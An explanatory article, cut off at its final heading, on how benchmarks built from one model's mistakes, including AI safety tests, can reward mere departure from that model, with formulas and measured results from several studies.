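# Whether safety benchmarks built from one model's mistakes reward any departure from that model

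## What does it mean to build a benchmark from one model's mistakes?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Some benchmark builders give a large collection of questions to an existing model and keep the ones it gets wrong. The resulting test is hard, but it is also biased against the model used for selection, which scores close to zero however good it is. A modified copy of that model can hardly score lower. This matters in AI safety because developers use such tests to judge whether a change has made a model behave better.

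Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions about popular misconceptions to test truthfulness. A model answers 700 of them correctly. The team discards those 700 and publishes the other 300, on which the model scores zero. Someone then trains the model a little further on data unrelated to misconceptions, which changes some of its answers. It now gets 40 of the published 300 right and 60 of the discarded 700 wrong. Its published score has risen from 0% to 13%, even though its total across all 1,000 questions has fallen from 700 correct answers to 680.

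A few terms help in discussing such cases. An item is one question or test case, together with the rule for scoring it. The candidate pool is all the items that existed before the team removed any, here 1,000. The target property is what the team wants to measure, here truthfulness. The reference model is the model whose wrong answers decide which items stay. The base model is the model as it stood before the change under test. (Engineers often use "base model" for a model that has had only its first, general stage of training. In the present sense a base model may just as well be a finished chat assistant.)

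The problem is most severe when the reference model is also the base model, as in the example. It is also severe when the two are closely related, for instance when they are versions trained from the same starting point. But a benchmark can stay in use long after its reference model is retired, and a researcher may then apply it to a model with no connection to the selection.

A model can score badly on a test built from its own mistakes without being a bad model. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, write that one could take any model that makes errors and test it only on those errors.

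### Three ways of building

In adversarial filtering, the builders start from a candidate pool and remove the items that a reference model gets right. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used a single reference model to filter 11,990 multiple-choice items from the written examination for would-be judges of Ukraine's appellate courts. To remove items that a model could guess without reading the question, Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, only the four answer options of each item, eight times in shuffled order, and dropped the items it got right five or more times. After that and a minor check for unreadable replies, 8,128 items remained. With the questions still hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% on them, below the 25% expected from random guessing, while GPT-5.6, a stronger OpenAI model that took no part in the selection, scored 51.5%.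 This filter tested guessing rather than normal answering, so the case differs from the example above, but it shows how specific a filter can be to the model used to build it.

An older algorithm, AFLite, works less directly. It trains many weak classifiers on a model's internal representations of the items, has them predict the answers to items outside their own training sets, and removes the items that most of them get right. It then repeats the process on the remaining items. *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of commonsense reasoning, introduced the method with representations from the language model RoBERTa. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied it to SNLI, a collection of 550,000 sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. About 182,000 pairs remained, and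 model accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. Because AFLite removes the items that simple classifiers can predict from a model's representations, rather than the items the model itself answers correctly, its reference model scores low but well above zero.

In adversarial collection, people write new items until they find ones the reference model gets wrong. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which crowdworkers learn at once whether the model answered their item correctly and have an incentive to fool it. ANLI, another test with sentence pairs, used three rounds of this. Crowdworkers tried to fool BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third, and ANLI's builders retrained the reference model each time on the data gathered so far. Part of TruthfulQA,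 a well-known test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, was built similarly, with OpenAI's GPT-3 as the reference model.

Bowman and Dahl use "adversarial filtering" to refer to collection as well. Phang and colleagues distinguish the two, which is useful in practice. After filtering, anyone who has the candidate pool can still test a changed model on the removed items. In collection, the equivalent items are failed attempts to fool the model, which the builders may not have saved and which nobody wrote to represent the whole subject.

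A panel filter drops an item when enough models in a group answer it correctly. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) gives the rules of two benchmarks built this way. For MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the builders removed questions that more than half of eight models got right. BigCodeBench-Hard contains programming tasks that fewer than half of a panel solved and that met other criteria. Under the MMLU-Pro rule, one model's answer determines whether a question is removed only when exactly four of the other seven models answered it correctly. A panel dilutes one model's influence less when its members resemble one another, and four of the eight models used for MMLU-Pro belonged to one family, Meta's Llama 2.

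Real projects mix these methods. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult academic questions, experts wrote the questions, and several leading models had to fail each one before a human reviewer looked at it. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models answered incorrectly, and kept 2,500 for the final set. They say that the low scores are "partially by design" and that small movements just above zero are weak evidence of progress.

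A benchmark can also keep items because models responded to them safely. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety for Japanese-language models, consists of harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused to answer, which is the safe response. If this selection favours any models, it favours the families on the panel. *JMedEthicBench* identifies this risk and tests for it. To judge which models a selection might favour, one therefore has to know whether items were kept because models failed on them or because models succeeded.

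### Why builders filter

The most common reason is that older tests no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Researchers call such tests saturated. Bowman and Dahl report that by 2021 models had approached or passed human performance on all nine tasks of GLUE, a widely used suite of language tests. When GLUE's organisers invited submissions for a harder successor, SuperGLUE, they had to reject most of them because the model BERT already did as well as a majority vote of human crowdworkers. BERT still did poorly on eight tasks, but those became saturated soon afterwards. Phan and colleagues give the same reason for creating *Humanity's Last Exam*, since leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, the exam on which MMLU-Pro is based.

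Benchmark builders could instead keep the easy items and use more items overall, but detecting small improvements would then require an expensive number of them. Bowman and Dahl compare a model that improves from 80% to 81% with one that improves from 98% to 98.1%. Each has removed a twentieth of its remaining errors, but detecting the first change takes a few thousand items and detecting the second takes about a hundred times as many. They estimate that 500,000 carefully labelled items would cost more than a million dollars, even on optimistic assumptions. Discarding the items that every model gets right is cheaper, and those items contribute nothing to a comparison.

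Crowdworkers leave unintended cues in the items they write, which often let a model answer a sentence-pair item without comparing the two sentences. Le Bras and colleagues also wanted to address this problem. They filtered out items that simple classifiers could predict, aiming to keep those that require the skill being tested.

The failures that safety researchers study are also rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT and among 0.07% of users in a given week. A random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about ten such messages, and the model might handle most of them acceptably. OpenAI tests its models on examples "adversarially selected for high likelihood of eliciting undesired responses", and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent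 ordinary traffic.

Saturation is another reason to build a benchmark from models' mistakes. In its documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI explains that recent models did almost perfectly on its standard set of requests for forbidden content, so the set no longer gave a useful signal and OpenAI would replace it with a harder one. In its documentation for the later GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI says it built the harder set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally.

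A test of that kind can show large gains. On OpenAI's set of difficult mental-health conversations, an automated grader found that 27% of the previous GPT-5 model's responses complied with the desired behaviour, compared with 92% of the updated model's. Undesired responses therefore fell by 89% on the test, while OpenAI estimated a fall of 65% in real traffic. For conversations that show emotional reliance on the chatbot, the falls were 94% on the test and about 80% in traffic. For self-harm and suicide, they were 61% on the test and 65% in traffic, so the selected test does not always give the larger figure. By OpenAI's own estimates, the update improved the model's conduct with actual users. It is harder to say how much the choice of items added to the test results, because OpenAI does not name the models whose failures guided the selection, and the test conversations were harder than ordinary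 ones in any case.

### Three claims about the score

Bowman and Dahl argued early on, without running an experiment, that a new model can climb a filtered leaderboard by making fewer errors than the reference model or just by making different ones, because the filtering removed the items that would expose the new errors. Researchers then have an incentive to build models that are "different without being better". Bowman and Dahl also described a way to exploit this, which is to train a new model while deliberately avoiding the data that went into the reference model, so that its idiosyncratic mistakes overlap less with the reference model's.

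The worry contains three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Filtering penalises the reference model, which scores lower than an equally good model that took no part in the selection.
- Almost any change to the reference model raises its score, including changes unrelated to the target property.
- The score measures mostly divergence, that is, how far a model's answers have moved from those of the reference model, and only to a small extent the target property.

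The evidence for the three claims differs in kind and amount, though people who raise the problem tend to go straight from the penalty to the conclusion about divergence. The penalty has the most direct support. Li proves that when the same answers are used for voting and scoring, a panel member's own vote can never raise its score on the remaining items. Phang and colleagues filtered four datasets with AFLite, using 18 models in turn as the reference model, and no model moved up the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model. Both works concern tests of ability, though, and a benchmark could penalise its reference model while ranking all other models fairly.

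Almost any change to the reference model raises its score on the filtered items, partly because that score starts at zero and cannot fall. This does not tell us how large the increase will be. It also does not fully apply to a base model that is merely related to the reference model, because such a model gets some of the remaining items right and can lose those points. Measuring the effect in practice requires changing a model in ways unrelated to honesty or safety and scoring it again on the filtered items.

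Whether the score mostly measures divergence depends on how much irrelevant changes raise it compared with relevant ones. Suppose that irrelevant training raises a model's score on a filtered truthfulness test by 2 points, and that training aimed at truthfulness raises it by 40. Almost any change would then raise the score, but the score would still mostly reflect truthfulness. If irrelevant training raised it by 30 points, a gain of 40 would be weak evidence of better truthfulness. A single score cannot distinguish these cases, because a model that corrects a mistake also departs from its old answer. Researchers can distinguish them by comparing the gain with that from an irrelevant change of similar size, or by examining the items that the benchmark's builders discarded.

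## Why can a random change look like an improvement?

Changing a model usually turns some of its wrong answers into right ones (gains) and some of its right answers into wrong ones (losses). A score on the full candidate pool reflects both. A benchmark that keeps only the base model's mistakes can show only the gains, because it leaves out every item the base model got right.

### The missing losses

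Suppose that the base model is also the reference model. Let *a* be its accuracy on the candidate pool. Let *g* be the chance that the changed model is right on an item that the base model got wrong, and *l* the chance that it is wrong on an item that the base model got right. The changed model then answers a share *a*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *a*)*g* of the pool correctly. Subtracting the old accuracy *a* gives

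true change = (1 − *a*)*g* − *al*

The filter removes every item that the base model got right. On what remains, the base model scores zero and the changed model scores *g*, so

reported change = *g*

The formula no longer contains the loss rate *l*. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions about misconceptions, *a* was 70%, *g* was 40 out of 300, or 13.3%, and *l* was 60 out of 700, or 8.6%. The true score fell by 2 points, while the published score rose by 13. This example quantifies Bowman and Dahl's warning about models that are merely different. Li's result about panel members, which cannot gain from their own votes, relies on similar accounting. The formulas assume that the answer key is correct, which is less safe to assume after filtering.

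The reported change exceeds the true one by *a*(*g* + *l*), which is never negative. Part of this excess comes from scale. If the change causes no losses, accuracy on the pool rises by (1 − *a*)*g*, and the filtered score magnifies this rise by 1/(1 − *a*), or five times when *a* is 80%. The direction is still right, and a reader who knows that the benchmark contains only hard items can allow for the magnification. The missing losses are more serious because they can make the filtered score rise when accuracy on the pool falls.

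Accuracy on the pool falls whenever the loss rate *l* is more than (1 − *a*)/*a* times the gain rate *g*, where *a* is the base model's accuracy. If the base model is right half the time, the loss rate has to exceed the gain rate. At 80% accuracy it only has to exceed a quarter of the gain rate, and at 99% about a hundredth. A filtered score can therefore hide a decline most easily when the base model was already accurate.

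Safety tests are often built from the mistakes of models that are already good, because the failures that interest safety researchers are rare. A developer might collect 10,000 dangerous requests, find that the current model handles 9,900 of them safely, and build a test from the other 100. Suppose a new version handles 50 of those 100 safely but fails on 60 of the 9,900 that the old one handled safely. Its test score rises from zero to 50%, even though it fails on 110 of the 10,000 requests and the old version failed on only 100.

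### Two possible answers

If a base model answers 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no items correctly and a fault then flips 10% of its answers at random, the fault will on average make 80 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. Accuracy on the full pool falls from 80% to 74%. But on the filtered benchmark, which contains only the 200 items the base model got wrong, the score rises from 0% to 10%.

That 10% is also the departure rate, the share of items on which the changed model answers differently from the base model. When each item has two possible answers, the filtered score exactly equals the departure rate on the kept items, whether or not the change to the model is random. The base model answered all of these items wrong, so any different answer is right and earns a point.

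The score alone therefore cannot show why the answers changed. A model that has learned the correct answers to 60 of the 200 kept items scores 30%, but so, approximately, does one that flips 30% of all its answers at random and loses about 240 of the 800 answers that the base model had right. Tossing a coin for every item would score about 50%. Reversing every answer would score 100%, though only 20% of the answers across the pool would be correct.

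### More than two answers

When an item has *k* possible answers, a model that departs from a wrong answer has *k* − 1 others to choose from, only one of which is right. If it chooses at random and departs at rate *d*, it gains at a rate of *d*/(*k* − 1). It loses at the full rate *d*, since any departure from a right answer is a mistake. Putting both rates into the formula for the true change gives *d*(1 − *ka*)/(*k* − 1), which is negative whenever *a* is greater than 1/*k*. Random departure therefore lowers the true accuracy of any model that does better than guessing, but raises its filtered score. The size of the increase depends heavily on *k*. The results below use the same base accuracy of 80% and a departure rate of 10%.

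| Possible answers | Filtered score after the change | Change in accuracy on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0% | −6.0 points |
| 4 | 3.3% | −7.3 points |
| 10 | 1.1% | −7.8 points |
| 100 | 0.1% | −8.0 points |

The last row resembles an open factual question, such as the year two countries signed a treaty. Replacing a wrong year with a random one will almost never give the right answer. If a changed model goes from 0% to 10% on a filtered set of such questions, random departure is a poor explanation for the gain. *Humanity's Last Exam* consists mostly of questions like this. Phan and colleagues report that 24% of its questions are multiple choice, with at least five options each, and that the rest require an exact answer. Blind guessing on the multiple-choice questions would earn at most about 5% of the total score.

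When a real model is slightly disturbed, though, it tends to switch to an answer to which it already gave a high probability, which may well be the right one, rather than to a random answer. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after compression, which reduces the memory and computing time a model needs, for instance by storing its numbers with less precision. They counted flips, meaning answers that switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only 2–4% of answers flipped on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, but 12–30% flipped on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems whose answers are also open.

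Dutta and colleagues attribute the low figure for TriviaQA to the questions being easy for these models, which got about 80% of them right. So an irrelevant change may still earn credit in an open format. For example, a compressed model that redoes a calculation can avoid a slip the original made without being any better at arithmetic.

### Why safety scoring is nearly binary

Many safety tests take free text as an answer, but that alone does not put them in the last row of the table, because the row depends on how the scoring rule sorts the text. Suppose an item asks for help making a weapon, and the grader fails any response that gives usable help. The base model gave such help, so the item stayed in the benchmark. The changed model passes if it refuses, but it also passes if it changes the subject, prints nothing or produces gibberish. The rule sorts all possible responses into two classes,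 and the base model's response to every kept item was in the failing class. The filtered score is the share of items on which the changed model's response is no longer in that class, for whatever reason.

A test of flattery can work the same way. If a model fails an item only when it endorses a user's false claim, any other response passes, even a confused one.

Safety scoring is close to the two-answer case but not identical to it, because a reworded response can get the same verdict. Instructions for a weapon still fail after the model rephrases them. A small disturbance might alter every sentence of a response without changing its verdict, so the share of responses whose text changes is a poor guide to the share whose verdict changes.

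A scoring rule can also require more than the absence of harm. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, which AI agents answer after searching the literature. Another model grades each answer against a checklist written for that question. Some criteria prohibit errors, such as inventing a citation or presenting an unresolved question as settled. Others require the answer to mention particular facts, acknowledge particular uncertainties and support particular claims with evidence. An empty answer would meet the prohibitions but fail these requirements. A safety test made up only of prohibitions is nearly binary, and each positive requirement moves it closer to the open-question case.

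The comparison with yes-or-no items holds less well for losses. Flipping a right answer to a yes-or-no item always makes it wrong, but random damage to a safe response counts as a loss only if it produces usable harmful help, which gibberish does not provide. Suppose that a model was safe on 80% of a pool of harmful requests, and that a fault then turns 10% of its responses into gibberish. Its filtered score rises from 0 to 10%, and its safety on the whole pool rises from 80% to 82%. The model has become less harmful in a narrow sense, but the damage shows up on ordinary requests, which are not in the pool.

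Losses do matter for changes that make a model more compliant. Further training that makes a model more eager to follow instructions may lead it to accept requests it used to refuse, and the filter has removed those requests. The filtered score could even rise if the same training also turned some of the base model's old failures into passes.

### Rerunning an unchanged model

A filtered score can also rise when the model hasn't changed. Language models usually choose each next piece of text partly at random, so the same model can fail an item once and pass it the next time. A filter based on a single attempt therefore keeps some items that the model failed only by chance, and the model will tend to pass some of these on a second run. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to be less extreme when measured again.

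The size of the effect depends on how often the model succeeds on each item. Let *p* be its success rate on an item over many attempts. The item survives a filter that requires *n* failures in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An item with a success rate of 90% survives one attempt only one time in ten, but when it does, the model still has a 90% chance of passing it on a rerun. If success rates range evenly from 0 to 1, the expected score on a rerun is the average of *p* over the surviving items:

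∫*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) ÷ 1/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The expected rerun score is one third after one failure, one sixth after four, and one tenth after eight in a row.

Rerunning the model on the full pool does not change its score on average, because an item with success rate *p* goes from fail to pass with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and from pass to fail with the same probability. The filter keeps only the items the model failed the first time, so a rerun on those items can raise the score but not lower it.

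Success rates on actual benchmarks are far from evenly spread across questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran four small open models ten times each on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. One of them, Llama 3, got 906 questions wrong all ten times and 524 right all ten times, so its results varied between runs on less than a third of the questions. If a benchmark keeps only the questions a model got wrong on one attempt, the model's expected score when rerun on them is *a*(1 − *r*), where *a* is its accuracy on all the questions and *r* is the share of the variation in single answers that comes from lasting differences between questions. Cacioli's figures for accuracy and *r* imply rerun scores between 2% and 10% for the four models. One third is therefore much too high for these models and questions, though a few points can still be as large as the difference between two versions of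 a model.

Some benchmarks show larger effects. Jeong picked out 657 questions that three models had all failed at a temperature of 0.3, a setting that allows a little randomness. At a temperature of 0, which removes the deliberate randomness, the same models passed 26.6%, 11.7% and 6.2% of those questions. The temperature had changed, but nobody had trained the models in between. Jeong concluded that their near-zero scores had been an artefact of the setting, and narrowed the set to the 423 questions that all three still failed. Even in this set, the verdict changed on 46.5% of the borderline items when the models answered again at a temperature of 0. An answer passes with half the points on its checklist, so a small difference in content can change the verdict.

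A model can fail a problem many times and still solve it later by chance. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B attempt each of 60 competition math problems 128 times, and it never solved 25 of them. In another 128 attempts at each problem, with no training in between, the same model solved 7 of those 25 at least once. By a common measure of progress, this would count as learning to solve 28% of the problems it had failed before. The average over 110 such comparisons was 17.6%. The simple formula, which assumes evenly distributed success rates, predicts about 50%, so it overstates the effect here too.

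Setting the temperature to 0 does not always remove chance from a model's score. Xu and colleagues ran the same untrained model twice at that setting on 200 other mathematics problems. The second run solved 6 problems that the first had missed and missed 9 that the first had solved. Most of these changes came from how the server handles many requests together. When they sent requests one at a time, changed verdicts in a similar comparison fell from 16 to 4. Phan and colleagues likewise attribute the non-zero scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* to noise in the models' answers, and chose to leave the affected questions in.

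A developer can cancel the rerun effect by running the base model again and comparing the changed model with that second result. This doesn't remove the advantage of departing from the base model, because even a perfectly repeatable model would fail every item built from its own mistakes again, so any change in its score would be an improvement.

### A case where both scores are known

Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to predict what short computer programs print. The exam was 889 programs that the base model had failed to predict in all four sampled attempts. When Schröder scored the base model with the randomness removed from its answers, it got 12 programs right, or 1.3%, and a repeated run gave the same result on every item. The base model therefore gained very little from being retested, well below the one sixth that the formula gives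 for four failures.

Schröder ran the first round of training, which used 300 programs, four times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training). Across the four resulting models there were 422 gains and 8 losses, and the average score rose from 1.3% to about 13%. The base model had only 12 right answers, so there was little room for losses.

Schröder then drew a new exam of 2,340 programs without considering the base model's answers. The base model got 8.3% of them right, and the models after the first round averaged 8.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. These models got right 3.8% of the items the base model had missed and got wrong 37.1% of those it had answered correctly. The formula for the true change gives 0.917 × 3.8 − 0.083 × 37.1, or 3.5 points gained and 3.1 points lost.

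The two exams differ in content as well as in selection. Schröder generated the first from 25 program templates and the second from 78. The gain rate on missed items was about 12% on the first exam and 3.8% on the second, so the missing losses explain only part of the gap between the two results. They do explain why the first exam looked so one-sided, and Schröder attributes the first round's apparent success largely to selection.

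The training did eventually work. Accuracy on the new exam rose to 13.8% after the second round and 16.7% after the third, and scores on the original exam rose in both rounds too. By then, each comparison was with a model that already had about a hundred or more right answers, so a new model could lose right answers as well as gain them. In the third round, the model gained 354 right answers on the original exam and lost 153.

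### How random are real changes?

The algebra doesn't determine how large *g* and *l* are for a given change to a given model. Of the changes researchers have measured, compression is perhaps the closest to a random one, since nobody compresses a model to make it more truthful or better at law. Dutta and colleagues found that most compression methods kept accuracy within about 1 point of the original, while as many as 13.6% of answers flipped, so gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A truly random change would have caused more losses than gains in any model that does better than guessing.

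A random change can look like an improvement because models are less sure of their wrong answers. Dutta and colleagues measured the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices on MMLU, where each question has four options. For the largest Llama 2 model, the gap averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One compression method changed 5.0% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), a study of disagreement between compressed copies of a model, reports that Proskurina and colleagues also found compression does disproportionate harm where the original model was already unsure.

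If one in three of those changed wrong answers landed on the right option, the rate expected by chance, the model would score 4.4% on a benchmark made from its own mistakes. Dutta and colleagues say the actual share is typically higher. The most disruptive combination they list, an 8-bit method on Yi-34b, changed 55% of the model's wrong answers and 36% of its right ones. At the same one-in-three rate, the changed model would score about 18%. A real change that brings no improvement can therefore do less harm than random departure on the full pool and still score higher on the filtered benchmark.

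The departure rate may be fairly predictable. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. Total variation, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, closely tracked how often a copy and its original differed on the most likely next token (a word or part of one). But this result covers only single tokens, and it does not separate gains from losses.

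Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, pushes the model in a particular direction, so it could in principle produce gains with few losses, but part of the change is random. Schröder retrained each of the four final models on the same data with a different random seed. On the new exam, the retrained copies gained 87, 70, 48 and 35 items against the originals and lost 57, 56, 56 and 55, while average accuracy hardly changed. On a benchmark made from the original models' mistakes, the copies would have scored roughly 2% to 4.5% from the change of seed alone.

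Purposeful training can also cause many losses. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own correct solutions and tested it on 1,163 medium-difficulty mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but the model lost 106 problems that it had usually solved before, while an untrained control typically lost 8. When they replaced the answer key with the model's own majority vote, three training runs with different seeds changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points on a smaller set of problems. In all three runs, the model also solved some problems that it had previously failed, so a test made from the base model's failures would have shown an improvement each time.

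There is less evidence on refusals and other safety behaviour. Xu and colleagues checked whether their training had made the model less willing to refuse harmful requests. A first test with 10 prompts suggested a fall of 10 points, but a test with 50 prompts did not confirm it. Three repetitions gave falls of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, and the team concluded only that any change was smaller than about 11 points.

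## How large is the effect when it is measured?

The arithmetic shows which way selection shifts a score, but the size of the shift depends on the models and the items. Three studies have measured it. Phang and colleagues filtered datasets against one model at a time, Li studied filters that use a panel of models, and Cacioli followed individual questions from one version of a model to the next. Two adversarially collected tests, ANLI and AdversarialQA, provide further figures, including the effect of retraining the reference model without trying to improve it. All this work tests abilities such as reading comprehension, programming and answering exam questions, not honesty or refusals, so the size of the effect may differ on a safety benchmark.

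### Filtering against one model at a time

Phang and colleagues asked whether a filtered test is harder for every model or mainly for the model used to filter it. They used four datasets and 18 language models with about 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). SNLI and MNLI contain sentence pairs, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice questions that require common sense about everyday situations.

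They used a version of AFLite that filters only the test items. For each reference model, they trained a copy on a small part of the training data and took its internal representations. In each round, they removed the test items that at least three quarters of 64 simple classifiers got right. The first round usually removed more than half of the test items.

Finally, they scored all 18 models on the remaining items. They had trained these models separately, on the full training data. The filter therefore never used the answers of the model being scored, only those of a relative with the same pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from general text). The experiment measures how much the penalty affects close relatives of the model used for filtering.

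Filtering made the tests harder for all the models, and stronger reference models generally made them harder still, though the weakest models did slightly better on three of the datasets as the reference model got stronger. Before filtering, most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI. After filtering based on the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb, so a filter based on a weak model keeps the items that break those rules.

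A filter of this kind does find items that are difficult in general, as Ovcharov also saw with the Ukrainian legal exam. Eleven of twelve other models guessed the answers to between 52% and 79% of the items that Claude Haiku's filter had rejected, without seeing the question. Each of the eleven guessed clearly fewer of the items that the filter had kept.

The ranking of the models was less stable. On MNLI and SNLI it changed greatly from one strong reference model to another, even excluding each model's result under its own filter. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA the stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied. When the filter used a model's own pretrained base, that model usually ranked several places lower than on the unfiltered test. The weakest models were already at the bottom and could not fall further, and no model rose.

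Phang and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for the unstable order. A strong filter leaves mostly items that are very hard for every model, so scores approach chance. Under the strongest filters on MNLI and SNLI, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, a range in which a few lucky answers can move a model several places. This explains the general reshuffling better than it explains the penalty on the reference model. If chance alone caused that penalty, some of the models near the bottom should have risen under their own filters.

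People also disagreed more about the kept items. The original datasets include labels from five people for each MNLI and SNLI test item used here. Agreement averaged about 88% on both full test sets and about 73% on the items that survived the strongest filter. Some of the reference models' "mistakes" may therefore be defensible answers.

The experiment supports the first claim, that filtering penalises the reference model, and extends it to models with the same pretraining. It doesn't test the second claim, because Phang and colleagues did not make an irrelevant change to a model and score it again. The results on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA count somewhat against the third claim, since we would not expect stronger models to keep scoring higher if the score measured mostly divergence.

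### Items written to beat one model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports ANLI scores that show the penalty in percentage points. Each crowdworker received a passage and a target label, and tried to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. Other people then checked the pairs that the model got wrong, and only confirmed pairs could enter the test sets.

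Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same ordinary sentence pairs, from SNLI and MNLI. This version of BERT was the reference model for the first round, but the RoBERTa reference models for the later rounds had additional training.

| Test items | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary items | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| ANLI round 1, written against BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| ANLI round 2, written against RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
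| ANLI round 3, written against RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa leads by 4 points on ordinary items and by almost 48 on the round 1 items, which were written to fool BERT. On items written to fool RoBERTa, BERT leads by 3.5 points in round 2 and 6.7 in round 3. The round 2 gap could be chance with 1,000 test items, but the round 3 gap is too large for that. The round 1 scores alone don't show that the two models were close. The test set excludes the round 1 attempts that BERT labelled as the crowdworkers intended, which were about 70% of the total.

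In rounds 2 and 3, Nie and colleagues used several copies of RoBERTa that differed only in their random seeds, and picked one at random for each sentence a crowdworker submitted. They hoped to stop people from exploiting the quirks of a single copy. The reference models still scored only 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds, well below the 33% that guessing would give. Nie and colleagues conclude that the crowdworkers had found weaknesses of this class of model, not just of one copy.

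These weaknesses partly persisted after further training. RoBERTa and another model, XLNet, were both trained on the ordinary data plus more than 160,000 ANLI examples. RoBERTa then scored higher on MNLI and led by 6 points on ANLI's first round, but XLNet led by 2 points on the second round and 4 on the third, the two rounds that crowdworkers had written to fool RoBERTa.

Phang and colleagues tested their own set of models on ANLI and saw a similar pattern. On rounds 2 and 3, most models scored near chance, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. They drew no strong conclusion because only BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large were both reference models and models under test.

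### What a panel changes

With a panel filter, the penalty depends on how often one model's vote decides whether an item stays. Li illustrates this with a made-up panel of four models, A, B, C and D, that keeps an item when fewer than half of them (none or one) answer it correctly. Whatever A does, the panel keeps the item if none of the other three gets it right and drops it if two or three do. A's vote matters only when exactly one of the others gets the item right, in which case the panel keeps the item if A fails it and drops it if A passes it.

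Suppose that a benchmark keeps four items regardless of A's vote, and that A gets two of them right. A's vote decides whether two more items stay, and each stays only if A fails it. A fails one and passes the other, so the benchmark keeps five items and A scores 2 out of 5. If an outside model E replaces A on the panel, and E passes the item that A fails and fails the one that A passes, the benchmark keeps the original four items plus the one that A passes. A then scores 3 out of 5, which is 20 percentage points higher than when it was on the panel.

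The general formula for this loss is

penalty = (*e* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)) / *n*

In this formula, *s* is A's score on the items kept when E votes, *e* is the number of items kept only when A votes, *f* is the number kept only when E votes, and *n* is the total kept when A votes. In the example, *s* is 0.6, *e* and *f* are 1, and *n* is 5, which gives 0.2. No term can be negative, so A's own vote can never raise its score, whatever the panel, voting threshold or items. But the formula applies only if A is scored on the same answers it used to vote. If A answers again, or if the benchmark scores a model related to A, the sign of the effect is uncertain and has to be measured.

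Li measured the effect using archived results from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. For each panel size, Li drew 100 random panels, kept only the tasks that fewer than half the panel solved, and measured how much higher a member scored when an outside model replaced it than when the outside model replaced another member. This penalty for being on the panel was 4.07 points with 8 models. It roughly halved each time the panel doubled, and was 0.39 points with 96 models. On MMLU, with the rule that MMLU-Pro used, the penalty fell more slowly, from 6.48 points with 8 models to 1.03 with 64.

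Other panel members from the same line, such as other Qwen models, increased a member's penalty by up to 0.25 points on BigCodeBench and by between 0.25 and 1.26 points on MMLU. This increase did not shrink as the panel grew.

BigCodeBench poses each task in two formats, one with a detailed description inside the code and one with a shorter instruction in ordinary language. Li had panels of 8 models vote with their answers to the first format, then scored them on the second. The penalty for voting fell from 4.05 points to 1.24, and across other panel sizes it consistently fell to about a third of its original size. Rewording the prompt doesn't change a model's ability, so about two thirds of the penalty is tied to the particular answers the model gave. The remaining third persists when the model gives new answers.

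Some of the effect also reaches models that never voted. For each of seven model lines, Li compared an 8-model panel that had four members from that line to a more mixed panel of similar strength. On the tasks that the concentrated panel kept, non-voting models from the same line scored 0.66 points lower relative to comparable models from other lines. The effect was clear for six of the seven lines, but always below one point, the threshold Li had set in advance for calling an effect material.

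The only comparable check on a safety test comes from *JMedEthicBench*. It kept questions that its panel of models had refused, so any bias should raise the scores of the panel's model families. Two of the five families, Claude and GPT, scored above the models from outside the panel. *JMedEthicBench* argues that a systematic bias would have raised all five, and attributes the two high scores to strong safety training. That is plausible, but real differences in safety could still hide a smaller bias.

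### A released benchmark

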